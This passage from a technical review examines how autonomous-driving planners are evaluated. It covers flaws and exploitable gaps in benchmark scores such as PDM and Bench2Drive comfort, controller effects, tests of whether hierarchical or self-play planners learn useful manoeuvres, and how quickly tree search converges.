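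The last two rows show that a car that starts at rest and never moves, with nobody coming near it, scores higher than one that gets past the lorry but comes too close to another car once. nuPlan prevents this with a multiplier that, as *Driving is a Game* explains, is 0 if the planner covers less than 20 per cent of the human's distance. According to *Sequence of Expert* (2025), nuPlan also multiplies by a direction component and includes speed-limit compliance in the average with a weight of 4. Even so, Karnchanachari and colleagues found that their measures reward conservative driving, and that planners that only avoid collisions and stay on the road can outscore planners that try to drive like people.

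A benchmark computes the score for each scene and then averages over scenes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) warns that multiplying the average components does not give the same number. If one of two drives hits a car and the other leaves the road, both score 0. If one drive does both and the other is clean, the average score is 0.46, even though the collision and road components average 0.5 in both cases. The component averages that *NAVSIM* lists for a car holding its speed and heading multiply out to 17.9, but its actual score is 20.6.

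A score means little unless the reader knows the formula, because the weights are a matter of judgement. Rankings seem to depend on the weights less than scores do. The top three entries in the 2024 *NAVSIM* competition kept their places when the organisers weighted all the components equally. *nuReasoning* tested five sets of weights on six versions of one planner, using a similar formula that replaces time to collision with similarity to the human's path. Giving comfort half the weight raised every version's score by 8 to 10 points, but the best and worst versions were the same under all five sets.

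### Why the return is not enough

The return that a tree-search planner already computes for every drive has two problems as a score. Planners with different rewards have returns on different scales and, more seriously, a bad drive can have a high return. Suppose a planner earns 1 point for each step of progress and loses 10 for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.9. A drive that makes progress for 20 steps and crashes on the last has a return of 7.4, while a drive that stops safely after 10 steps has a return of 6.5. Discounting reduces the penalty for the late crash to about 1.4 points.

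The planner also picks actions for their high return. If the reward leaves something out, such as the discomfort of the driver behind, the planner does not take it into account and the return does not measure it. Judging the driving therefore requires measures that the planner did not optimise. The return is still the right measure of how well a search finds high-return actions, for instance when comparing two searches that share one reward.

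Benchmark scores have the same problem once developers train on them. Yang and colleagues report that developers now commonly use the PDM score directly as a training reward, and warn that a composite score can rise because a planner exploits an easy component. They also note that published scores are now close together. Most planners in their survey that build on large pretrained models score between 89 and 92, so a one-point gain is hard to interpret even if the score is sound.

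### Driving against traffic at no cost

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for bad driving that the PDM score does not penalise. Driving direction was an obvious candidate because *NAVSIM*'s software measures it but gives it a weight of zero.

They started with drives along the centre line of the route and shifted each one sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, leaving the speed unchanged. They kept a pair of original and shifted drives only if both passed the collision and road checks, covered the same distance to within 0.1 metres, and had the same results for time to collision and comfort. They also used the map to confirm that the shifted car was going the wrong way. This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The shifted cars drove an average of 8.80 metres against the traffic direction in a four-second drive. The average scores of the original and shifted drives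 differed by 0.000019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The size of that difference is expected, because Zhu and colleagues had matched everything that counts towards the score. The test shows that such drives exist in real road scenes, and that the other checks do not always catch them indirectly, for example through a near miss with an oncoming car. It does not measure how often wrong-way driving escapes a penalty. The missing information was already available, since the software's own direction check gave 31 of the 42 wrong-way drives a zero. If direction had been a multiplier, the wrong-way drives would have scored 0.797 lower on average.

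Zhu and colleagues then examined planners first trained to imitate human drivers and later improved by reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive, which comes in two sizes, and NoRD used the PDM score as their reward. For DiffusionDrive, they compared the first and second released versions, which may differ in more than their training. Heading jitter measures how much the planned path wobbles from side to side.

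| Planner | PDM score | Direction compliance | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

The losses in direction compliance are small in absolute terms, but for the smaller ReCogDrive the shortfall from full compliance grew by about two thirds, from 0.020 to 0.033. Junctions, where the right direction can be ambiguous, do not explain the drop, because a version of the measure that ignores them also fell, from 0.993 to 0.982.

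NoRD improved on all three measures. Zhu and colleagues point out that it started from a much lower score and so had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from learning strange paths, though they did not test this. NoRD's result shows that a planner can be trained on an incomplete score without getting worse at what the score leaves out.

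NoRD also shows how a component of the score can mislead. Its progress score rose by 0.091, even though its planned drives became slower and shorter. This happened because the scoring software records zero progress for any drive that fails a safety check, and the share of drives that passed increased from 81.7 to 92.3 per cent. Among the drives that passed, progress barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847.

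Comfort counts towards the PDM score, but the limits are so generous that it rarely separates one planner from another. A car may brake at up to 4.05 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2.40 m/s². Zhu and colleagues found that only 410 of 291,504 drives failed the comfort check across all the planners and scenes they evaluated. Nearly every drive that passes the safety checks therefore gets the two twelfths for comfort.

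The second version of *NAVSIM* fixes some of this. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) score driving direction and traffic lights as multipliers, and add lane keeping and stricter comfort checks to the average. They also ignore a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene, so a planner can cross into the opposite lane to get around an obstacle without penalty. They accept that this could hide real failures, because human drivers also make mistakes.

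Zhu and colleagues rescored the same drives with the extended formula. Its extra components exposed the deterioration in both planners, but the total score of ReCogDrive's smaller version still rose, from 0.834 to 0.854, while its lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802. DiffusionDrive's gain shrank to 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Comfort scores for standing still

A scoring formula can also include a measure that records the wrong thing. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in the comfort score of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. The score uses nuPlan's comfort limits, which nuPlan applies to short scenes. On a long route, almost every car would break a limit somewhere, so Bench2Drive divides the drive into one-second segments and reports the percentage that are comfortable.

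A stationary car meets every comfort limit. If a car gives a rough ride for 20 seconds and then gets stuck for 80, 80 of its 100 segments count as comfortable. Errors in the code added to this bias by failing most segments in which the car was moving. The simulator records 20 times a second but the code assumed 10, which doubled the measured jerk. The code also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so the rates were about 57 times too large.

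Across eight driving models, comfort scores correlated almost perfectly with time spent stationary (r = 0.97). The two models with the highest comfort scores, UniAD and VAD, stood still for 46 and 48 per cent of the time and had the lowest overall driving scores.

Correcting the code reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because each second a car spent stuck still counted as comfortable. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length and scored those instead of seconds, so a car had to move to score. The correlation fell to 0.06. VAD's comfort score dropped from 45.95 to 37.21, while UniAD's rose from 39.28 to 72.93 because most of its actual driving had been smooth.

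As Aghajanzadeh and colleagues note, the fall to 0.06 shows only that the correction removed the effect it was meant to remove. To check whether the new score measures comfort, they compared it with speed relative to the surrounding traffic, expecting faster cars to be less comfortable. The correlation was −0.69, versus −0.41 for the old score. This is encouraging, but eight models are too few to confirm that the new score measures comfort.

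Under the faulty score, models with better driving scores appeared to drive less comfortably (r = −0.73), which wrongly suggested that handling difficult situations well required harsh driving. With the corrected score, and after allowing for differences in speed, the trade-off was not detectable.

### The controller between the plan and the road

Bench2Drive's controller sometimes overrides the planner's steering. It computes one steering angle towards a point about 4 metres along the planner's path and another towards the next target point on the route. It uses the route's angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off course. The designers wanted steadier driving on straight roads, but in some scenarios the controller replaced the planner's steering in more than half of all time steps.

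Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off and reran two models on the benchmark's ten development routes. They also tested a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the target points.

| Model | Original controller | Planner's own steering | Target points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed | 48.57 | – | – |

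Under the new controller, UniAD lost almost two thirds of its score and completed none of the routes successfully, whereas VAD's results barely changed. The two had scored about the same under the original controller. The constant-speed car had scored 48.57, less than five points below either of them, so a car could earn most of their score without seeing anything.

The last column shows results after correcting a mismatch between training and testing. UniAD was trained with target points about 5 metres ahead, but the benchmark placed them a median of 65 metres ahead. With only ten routes, each success adds ten percentage points to the success rate, so small differences in that rate mean little. A 34-point fall in the driving score is harder to explain by chance.

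The controller can even reverse the apparent effect of training. Zhu and colleagues ran several planners in a closed-loop simulator under two conditions. In one, a controller steered a simple model of a car along each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. Both conditions used the same 288 scenes and traffic, and each planner replanned every half second.

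| Planner | Score change after training, with controller | Score change after training, with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

For Qwen-Drive, another planner trained in two stages, reinforcement learning reduced road departures from 66 to 27 with the controller but raised them from 26 to 111 with playback. The difference built up as the planner replanned. When Zhu and colleagues made Qwen-Drive follow its first plan to the end without replanning, the choice between controller and playback changed its score by only 0.005.

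In an earlier set of playback runs, Zhu and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the trained planner's plans included slowing down. But the next plan, made half a second later, typically set a higher speed for the same moment, by about 2 m/s on average, so the car never slowed as planned. A controller that follows the plan less exactly may damp this cycle, although they have not isolated the cause. Anyone publishing a score should at least name the controller and say whether it can override the planner.

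### Checking a score before relying on it

Users of a score can check for most of these faults beforehand, starting with trivial baselines. On unfiltered recordings, a car that held its speed and heading scored 79 out of 100 on the PDM score, while human drivers scored 91. *NAVSIM* therefore removed the scenes in which that car did well and those in which the human driver scored badly. The constant-speed car then scored about 21 and the humans 95.

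That low score follows directly from the filtering, so a more informative baseline is a small network that receives the car's speed, acceleration and goal but has no view of the road. This network still scored 65.6, so a planner with cameras that scores 84 is about 18 points better.

Two useful baselines for the 2018 bottleneck test are a car that always accelerates towards the gap and a car that always waits. The first would get through ahead of the oncoming car in at most about three quarters of the runs, if the oncoming car's speeds are spread evenly over the tested range. The second never meets the oncoming car in the gap, and it succeeds if the time limit is long enough. A planner's success rate is evidence of judgement only if it is higher than both baselines' rates.

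An evaluation should also report the components of the score separately. It should count collisions and road departures, and give progress both for all drives and for only those that passed the safety checks. The second progress figure would have shown that NoRD was not getting any further. For comfort, the largest jerk and the hardest braking are more useful than a pass rate of 99.86 per cent. Separate scores for driving abilities such as merging can help in the same way.

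Finally, a tester can check the scorer on deliberately bad drives. The tester spoils one thing in a good drive and, before running the scorer, writes down how far the score should fall. The PDM score would do poorly on this test. It gives 0.58 to a car that never moves, can leave a wrong-way drive's score unchanged, and does not count a collision as the car's fault when the car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. If spoiling a drive does not lower its score, the tester can add a component or report that behaviour separately. A planner trained on the revised score may exploit a new gap, so the tester needs to rescore the bad drives after each change to the formula and check the trained planner's own drives just as closely.

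## Testing whether the planner has learned useful sub-behaviours

Kurzer and colleagues tested a planner called DeCoH-MCTS in 2018. Its macro-actions come partly from the designers and partly from the search, so judging what it has learned starts with separating these two sources.

### How DeCoH-MCTS learns

The designers wrote start and end conditions for four macro-actions.

| Macro-action | May start | Ends |
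|---|---|---|
| Overtake | Behind a slower vehicle, with a lane to the left | Ahead of that vehicle |
| Merge in | Outside the desired lane | In the desired lane |
| Make room | At any time | At any time |
| To desired velocity | Not at the desired speed | At the desired speed |

They also decided which primitive actions each macro-action may use. In every iteration, each car picks a macro-action and then a primitive action within it, and only the primitive actions move the simulated cars. When a car's macro-action ends, the car picks the next one without waiting for the others. At both levels, the search learns to favour choices that have led to high returns, as is usual in MCTS.

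The planner discards its search tree after each primitive action and keeps no record that it was in the middle of an overtake. This lets a car abandon a macro-action as soon as the traffic changes. However, the planner carries over only the designers' conditions from one scene to the next, and nothing it worked out about overtaking.

A search with two levels has to decide which choice deserves credit for a reward. DeCoH-MCTS uses a *bounded return*, which counts rewards only up to the end of the macro-action that a choice belongs to. In the example that Kurzer and colleagues give, a car begins an overtake by changing lane to the left. The overtake ends after three steps and the simulated drive after four, so the two choices get different returns:

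$$G_{\text{overtake}} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4, \qquad G_{\text{left}} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3$$

Suppose the car loses 1 point for leaving its lane, earns 2 and 3 on the next two steps, and then loses 4 for having to brake hard. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the lane change gets a return of 3.2 over the first three steps, and the decision to overtake gets 0.3 over all four. The search learns that overtaking was barely worthwhile here, but that changing lane was a good way to do it.

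This stops problems later in the drive from distorting what the search learns about the manoeuvre. But a different way of overtaking might have avoided the hard braking, and the inner policy is not rewarded for finding it. Each macro-action can be the best way to reach its own end condition without the whole drive being the best possible. MAXQ, the earlier framework that the planner's hierarchy is based on, provably converges to this weaker kind of optimum.

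Each car's own reward $r^i$ covers safety, efficiency and comfort, plus a term for getting closer to its desired speed and lane. That last term speeds up the search without changing which plan is best. The planner then adds the rewards of the other cars:

$$r^i_{\text{coop}} = r^i + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} r^j$$

The cooperation factor $\lambda$, like the weight that Lenz and colleagues varied in their merge, runs from 0 (egoistic) to 1 (fully cooperative). If braking lowers a car's own reward by 1 point and raises that of the car behind it by 3, braking is the better choice when $\lambda$ is above one third. The planner assumes that all drivers have the same reward function.

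The cars don't communicate, so each can choose only its own action. The search records results for joint actions, meaning combinations of what all the cars do, and averages them to value one car's action:

$$Q(s,a^i) = \frac{1}{N(s,a^i)} \sum_{\mathbf{a}\,\ni\, a^i} N(s,\mathbf{a})\,Q(s,\mathbf{a})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is a joint action that includes car $i$'s action $a^i$, and $N$ is the number of trials. Suppose the middle car has tried pulling out ten times. In eight trials the rear car stayed in lane and the average return was 0.7. In the other two the rear car also pulled out, the cars collided, and the average return was −2. The value of pulling out is then 0.16. The collisions also lower the rear car's values, so it tries that combination less often, and the value of pulling out rises for the middle car. Each car occasionally picks an action at random, because a fixed selection rule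 may not reach an equilibrium when several players choose at once.

### The overtaking test

In the test of the first goal, three cars start in the right-hand lane and the two behind want to go faster than the one in front. Each car runs its own copy of the planner with $\lambda = 1$, 2,000 iterations per search and steps of 2 seconds. The first search produced these plans:

| Car | Macro-action | Planned primitive actions |
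|---|---|---|
| Rear | Overtake | left, left, accelerate, accelerate, hold, hold, right, right |
| Middle | Overtake | left, accelerate, accelerate, hold, right, hold, hold, hold |
| Front | Make room | accelerate, hold, brake, hold, hold, brake, accelerate, hold |

Both overtakes follow from the same start and end conditions, but they differ sensibly. The rear car moves out two lanes because the middle car is about to occupy the next one, a response nobody programmed into the planner.

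Kurzer and colleagues describe the rear car as accelerating to get in front of both others, however, and its plan would not achieve this. The rear and middle cars each accelerate twice, and the middle car does so one step earlier. If an acceleration adds the same speed to every car, the rear car starts 20 metres behind the middle car and ends up further behind. It can pass only the front car before it returns to its lane. In the simulated drive it did get ahead of both before returning, so the later searches must have changed the plan.

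The label "make room" means little by itself, since a macro-action that can start and end at any time fits every sequence. The front car's plan only partly supports the label. The car never changes lane, and its first action is to accelerate away from its desired speed. This opens a gap behind it, which may help a car that is following too closely, but it also makes the front car harder to pass. If each acceleration or braking action changes the speed by 4 m/s, as braking does in Zhou's thesis, the front car is 16 metres further along after 8 seconds, when the middle car is due to move back in, than if it had held its speed. Its second braking action comes just before the rear car moves back and could help, but the timing could also be chance, because the search reaches the later steps of a plan in few of its trials and gathers little information about them.

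A simple check would be to replace the front car with one that holds 15 m/s. If the other two then take longer or earn a lower return, the front car was making room. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 for the front car alone would show whether its behaviour depends on the others' interests.

The published result covers one configuration and shows that the planner can find two different ways of overtaking. Without a success rate or a comparison with flat search in this scenario, it doesn't show how reliably the planner finds them or whether the macro-actions helped. A stronger test would check whether a behaviour appears when needed, adapts to the situation and carries over to new scenes, and whether removing it lowers performance.

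### Does the behaviour appear when needed?

For the 2018 planner, a tester could vary the starting positions, run a few hundred searches and count the overtakes. Some of the tests should use scenes where overtaking is pointless, for example because the front car already drives at 25 m/s. A planner that also overtakes in those scenes has not learned when to overtake.

Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill (2025), in *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a scene in which the useful behaviour is easy to recognise. The ego vehicle is in the left lane behind a slow car, with another slow car beside it on the right. To escape this "trap", it has to slow down, drop behind the second car and change lanes twice. Their hierarchical controller, in which an upper level sets a target lane and speed and a lower level steers and accelerates, escaped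 in 97.67 per cent of 300 tests. A single-level controller never escaped and kept following the car in front.

The discount factor of 0.8 may explain much of this, because a reward ten decisions away counts for only 11 per cent of its value. During its own training, the upper level set a new target only after reaching the previous one, so the benefit of escaping was fewer decisions away. More random exploration did not help the single-level controller. But the number of levels was not the only difference, because a rule-based controller also did the steering while the upper level learned.

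The hierarchical controller had an accident in 2.33 per cent of tests, and the single-level one had none. Every test started with the same gaps, and escaping was always the right choice, so the tests did not measure whether either controller would hold back when escaping was wrong.

Bench2Drive covers more behaviours. It has 44 types of scenario with five routes each, as *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) describes, and sorts them into five driving abilities. According to *BLUE* (2026), the score for an ability is the success rate on its routes, and the overall figure is the mean of the five. *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) lists scores for several driving models, including these:

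| Model | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Give way | Traffic signs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 14.10 | 17.78 | 21.67 | 10.00 | 14.21 | 15.55 |
| DriveMoE | 34.67 | 40.00 | 65.45 | 40.00 | 59.44 | 47.91 |
| Orion | 25.00 | 71.11 | 78.33 | 30.00 | 69.15 | 54.72 |
| SimLingo | 54.01 | 57.04 | 88.33 | 53.33 | 82.45 | 67.03 |

A planner's mean score does not show how well it performs each manoeuvre. Orion's mean is 12 points lower than SimLingo's, but Orion overtakes more reliably. Orion also fails three out of four merges.

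Ability scores can also show when a change improves one ability but worsens another. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) extended an existing model, TFv6, with a method for scoring candidate speeds. The give-way score rose from 40 to 50 per cent, while the overtaking score fell from 97.77 to 77.78 per cent. Most published give-way scores are multiples of ten, which suggests that the category has only ten routes and that the gain amounts to one route.

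A single ability can cover several sub-behaviours. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) explains that "overtaking" in Bench2Drive means getting around anything that blocks the lane. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports that the planner PLUTO has an average driving score of 100 for parked obstacles but 13.4 for construction sites, a difference that averaging the two would hide.

A planner can learn behaviours that nobody defined. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in GigaFlow, a simulator in which copies of the policy drive all the vehicles. They wrote no scenarios and used no human driving data. The reward covered reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. They report that cars learned to zipper-merge, resolve gridlock and make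 multi-point turns to get around accidents.

Observing a behaviour does not show how reliably it appears. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a smaller policy in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and built scenes to measure how often it behaved as needed. In 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes in time in all but one. With a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, it stopped in 39 per cent of scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them in 15 per cent of scenes and usually passed behind them in the rest. Some yielding to pedestrians emerged even though the reward included nothing about them, but not enough for a real street.

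### Removing a behaviour or its cue

A planner that overtakes may not need an "overtake" macro-action. The direct test is to delete that macro-action and run the same scenes with the same number of iterations. If performance stays the same, the planner can overtake by combining the remaining macro-actions, and "overtake" was only a convenient label for the behaviour.

*MAGIC* (Lee, Cai and Hsu, 2020) does something similar by changing the whole set of macro-actions. A neural network takes the situation as input and outputs seven short manoeuvres, each a turn at fixed steering and speed followed by a straight stretch. A tree search then plans with those seven and estimates the return it can achieve. Training adjusts the network to produce sets that raise this estimate, which measures how useful the macro-actions are for planning.

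The car had to cross a crowded junction without traffic rules, modelled on Meskel Square in Addis Ababa, while inferring where the other drivers were heading. Lee and colleagues ran closely related searches with different actions:

| Actions available to the search | Average return |
|---|---|
| Learned macro-actions, chosen for the situation | 58.6 |
| Learned macro-actions, the same set everywhere | 15.9 |
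| Handcrafted macro-actions | 13.1 |
| Primitive actions only | 14.8 |

The standard error is 2.0 in each case, so the lower three are practically equal. Handcrafted macro-actions did no better than primitive ones, and only the learned set that varied brought a large gain. This is good evidence that the macro-actions were useful as a group, but it doesn't show which ones mattered, because Lee and colleagues never removed them one at a time.

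Macro-actions can also improve the quality of the driving. De Cooman and Suykens defined options by hand for changing lane, changing speed in steps of 2 m/s, carrying on as before and braking in an emergency. They defined no option for overtaking, so the upper policy had to assemble it from the others. They compared four policies on a simulated motorway: one without options, one that ran a single option at a time, one that combined a speed option with a lane option, and a hybrid that used lane options but chose its speed freely.

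De Cooman and Suykens trained each of the four policies ten times. The hybrid policy had the highest average reward and varied least between runs. When they tested the best version of each policy, all four performed similarly, so using options made little difference overall. Lane changes were more regular with options, taking about 5 seconds nearly every time, whereas without options they were often abrupt. In an overtaking test, the single-option policy was slower because it could not accelerate while changing lane.

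Replacing the fixed speed steps with a free choice of speed improved the driving, so those particular options were probably a hindrance, although the learning method changed at the same time. None of the policies crashed, but the options do not explain this, because the policy without them had the same safety limits.

A policy learned through self-play has no list of macro-actions to delete from, so a tester can instead remove the cue that should trigger the behaviour. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59 per cent of scenes. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. The cars had learned to avoid each other, but showed no sign of using the line to decide who went first.

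Sisask and colleagues gave no penalty for crossing stop lines, because most of those in Tartu only require drivers to yield. Their result therefore does not show that GigaFlow's policy ignores stop lines too.

### Adapting to small differences

In *MAGIC*, nearly all of the gain came from fitting the macro-actions to the situation. The network receives the car's intended path and an estimate of the other vehicles' positions and intentions. Either input alone gave most of the gain, with returns of 56.6 and 53.7. In one published example, the car is behind a slow vehicle, and the proposed manoeuvres concentrate on passing it and returning to the intended path.

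A planner may have the right manoeuvre and still fail because it cannot correct a small error while carrying it out. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this in ordinary turns at junctions. They tested six leading end-to-end models on 269 turns from three photorealistic closed-loop simulators. On *NAVSIM*, which scores plans made from positions on or near a human driver's path, the models with a score planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully. In closed loop, the six models passed an average of 36 per cent, even under a more relaxed rule. Most failures had little to do with traffic. The cars typically left the road or hit something beside it, and at-fault collisions with other vehicles made up about a tenth of the failures.

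To find the cause, Gao and colleagues started each turn in the HUGSIM simulator from eight slightly different states. The starts differed in distance to the junction, or by half a metre sideways, 3 degrees in heading or 1 m/s in speed. For most models, 23 to 41 per cent of turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. Successful and failed drives diverged inside the junction, where the failing car's heading drifted and the model corrected it too little. The approach did not explain the difference, because the cars had corrected their initial heading errors by the time they were 10 metres from the junction.

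Two interventions support this explanation. In the first, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to turns that a model normally passed. Three models then failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres instead caused one failure in 176 runs. In the second, they reran failed turns and rotated each new plan to cancel the car's heading error, usually by a degree or two. The car then passed 36 of 71 turns. It passed three when the plans were rotated by the same angle in a random direction.

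The correction relies on the human driver's path, which a model does not have on the road, so it can help diagnose failures but cannot correct them in real driving. It accounts for about half of the failed turns tried. The side on which a rotation caused failures also differed between models, so they may not share a single fault.

The same method would suit the 2018 overtaking test. Moving the middle car by a few metres, or making it pull out one step later, would show whether the rear car's two lane changes are a response to the middle car or a sequence that happened to work.

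### Carrying over to new scenes

*MAGIC* also did well in SUMMIT, a second simulator with more realistic physics. The learned macro-actions achieved a return of 32.2, compared with 4.9 for the handcrafted ones and −8.2 for primitive actions. The handcrafted version covered slightly more distance than the learned one but stalled almost three times as often. The learned macro-actions carried over to different physics and random new traffic, but both simulators used the same junction, so they were not tested on a different road.

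De Cooman and Suykens kept the motorway the same but made the traffic denser than in training. The policy without options and the hybrid seemed to perform better than the two that relied on fixed speed steps.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy on far more unfamiliar roads. After training on eight artificial maps, randomly stretched and flipped, it outperformed specialist planners on CARLA, nuPlan and a benchmark built from the Waymo data, without further training. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and they considered none of the collisions its fault. These results are strong evidence that the policy as a whole works on new roads, but weaker evidence that individual behaviours do, because the nuPlan and Waymo scenarios last only 8 to 14 seconds and leave little time for a multi-point turn around an accident.

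The smaller policy from Tartu transferred to CARLA much less well, scoring 29 out of 100 on the test routes, against 93 for GigaFlow's. It had about a tenth as many parameters and had trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, so the gap does not refute the GigaFlow result. In one failure, the car pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle, and both vehicles braked and stayed where they were. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

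The variety of roads in training strongly affects how often a planner causes collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained by self-play on 10 maps had at-fault collisions in 42.8 per cent of tests with IDM traffic. The rate fell to 5.8 per cent with 1,000 maps and 3.8 per cent with 50,000. A behaviour that looks well learned on a few roads may therefore fail on others.

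It may also depend on the simulator, as the share of turns passed in *LaWanle* shows:

| Driver | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4.3% | 9.2% | 57.1% |
| WA-JEPA | 8.9% | 33.3% | 68.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66.0% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| garage | 54.2% | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| Gao and colleagues' own policy | 75.9% | 56.4% | 46.6% |
| Recorded human drive | 100% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

Models usually did best in the simulator on which their developers had trained them or reported results. WA-JEPA was the best of the released models at turning on HUGSIM but failed nine turns in ten on AlpaSim, so testing it only on HUGSIM would have been misleading.

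Gao and colleagues then tried to teach a lane-keeping model to turn by training 5 per cent of its parameters. They trained it first on recordings of human driving, then on states it reached while driving in AlpaSim, each labelled with a path back to the human driver's line. Its pass rate on AlpaSim rose from 19 to 51 per cent after the first stage and to 76 after the second. It also rose from 11 to 56 per cent on Odyssey and from 3 to 47 on HUGSIM, although the model had trained on neither.

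When the model was trained without examples from its own driving, its pass rate on turns was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on the three benchmarks. When it was trained without a set of rules that controlled its speed, its overall AlpaSim score fell by 0.12, but it still passed about as many turns.

Extra training on deliberate errors was less useful. Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the planner to steer back. It recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, against 14 for a control version trained equally long without them. But it passed no more ordinary turns than the control on any benchmark, and on HUGSIM it passed 17 percentage points fewer. It had learned to undo the push, partly by following the navigation route more closely, and on Odyssey that route can be metres from the correct lane.

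They next shifted the route at random during this training so that the model would rely on it less. The pass rate on Odyssey rose by 8 to 9 percentage points. However, the control version improved by about 5 points when given the same number of extra training steps and no new data, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

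## Measuring whether hierarchical search converges faster than flat search

In 2018 Kurzer and colleagues also wanted their hierarchical planner to converge faster than flat MCTS. A search has converged when more iterations no longer improve its plan. To measure how quickly this happens, testers run the same planner with different budgets, such as 100, 500 and 2,000 iterations, and plot its driving quality against the budget.

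On such a graph, "converges faster" can mean that a planner finds a better plan within a fixed budget, that it needs a smaller budget to reach a fixed quality, or that its plan is better once extra iterations have stopped helping. A planner can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Kurzer, Fechner and Zöllner (2020), in *Accelerating Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Learned Heuristics*, added a neural network to a related tree-search planner, so that the search began with actions the network considered promising. They measured how often the planner avoided a collision. In one of their 15 scenarios, the results were:

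| Planner | 100 iterations | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 2% | 16% | 62% | 95% | 97% |
| Search with network | 28% | 62% | 72% | 84% | 78% |

At 500 iterations, the network raised the success rate from 16 to 62 per cent. It also cut the budget needed for a 60 per cent success rate from 2,000 iterations to 500. But only the search without the network reached 90 per cent, which took 4,000 iterations. A claim that one planner is "four times faster" is therefore meaningful only for a stated success rate, and doesn't show which planner is eventually better.

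### How quickly the choices multiply

Flat search has trouble in these scenarios mainly because several cars choose at the same time. With five primitive actions each, two cars have 25 joint actions at every step. The number of possible joint plans grows as follows:

| Steps | One car | Two cars | Three cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 2 | 25 | 625 | 15,625 |
| 4 | 625 | 390,625 | 244 million |
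| 8 | 390,625 | 153 billion | 60 quadrillion |

Suppose a search for two cars runs 1,000 iterations, each adding one state to the tree. If it spread them evenly, it would cover the 650 states that the cars can reach in the first two steps and about 2 per cent of those at the third. With 2-second steps, the search would cover little beyond the first 4 seconds.

MCTS does better than this because it concentrates on actions that have done well. Kurzer and colleagues' method also lets the tree grow deeper once each car has tried each of its five actions, which can take as few as five joint trials instead of 25. Even so, search trees stay shallow. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues, 2026) gave each car 15 actions and assumed that its neighbours would hold their speed. The tree almost always stopped at the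 fourth step, even with many iterations. A planner has to use rollouts to evaluate everything beyond the tree.

### Where macro-actions save work and where they add choices

Macro-actions save the most work when their inner policies are fixed. *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) limits its planner to three choices: follow the lane, change left or change right. A ready-made driver model carries out each choice, taking 2 seconds for lane following and 4 for a lane change. A 9-second plan therefore contains at most five choices, which gives the ego vehicle at most $3^5 = 243$ sequences, although the tree also branches over what other drivers might do. The planner can repeat its search ten times a second.

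The 2018 planner, DeCoH-MCTS, has to find the inner policies during the search, so its savings are less certain. Suppose a car can start any of $m$ macro-actions, each of which allows $k$ of the five primitive actions and lasts $L$ steps. There are then $m k^L$ combinations of macro-action and primitive actions to search, compared with $5^L$ for flat search.

| Steps per macro-action | Flat | Four macro-actions, three primitives each | Four macro-actions, four primitives each |
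|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 25 | 36 | 64 |
| 3 | 125 | 108 | 256 |
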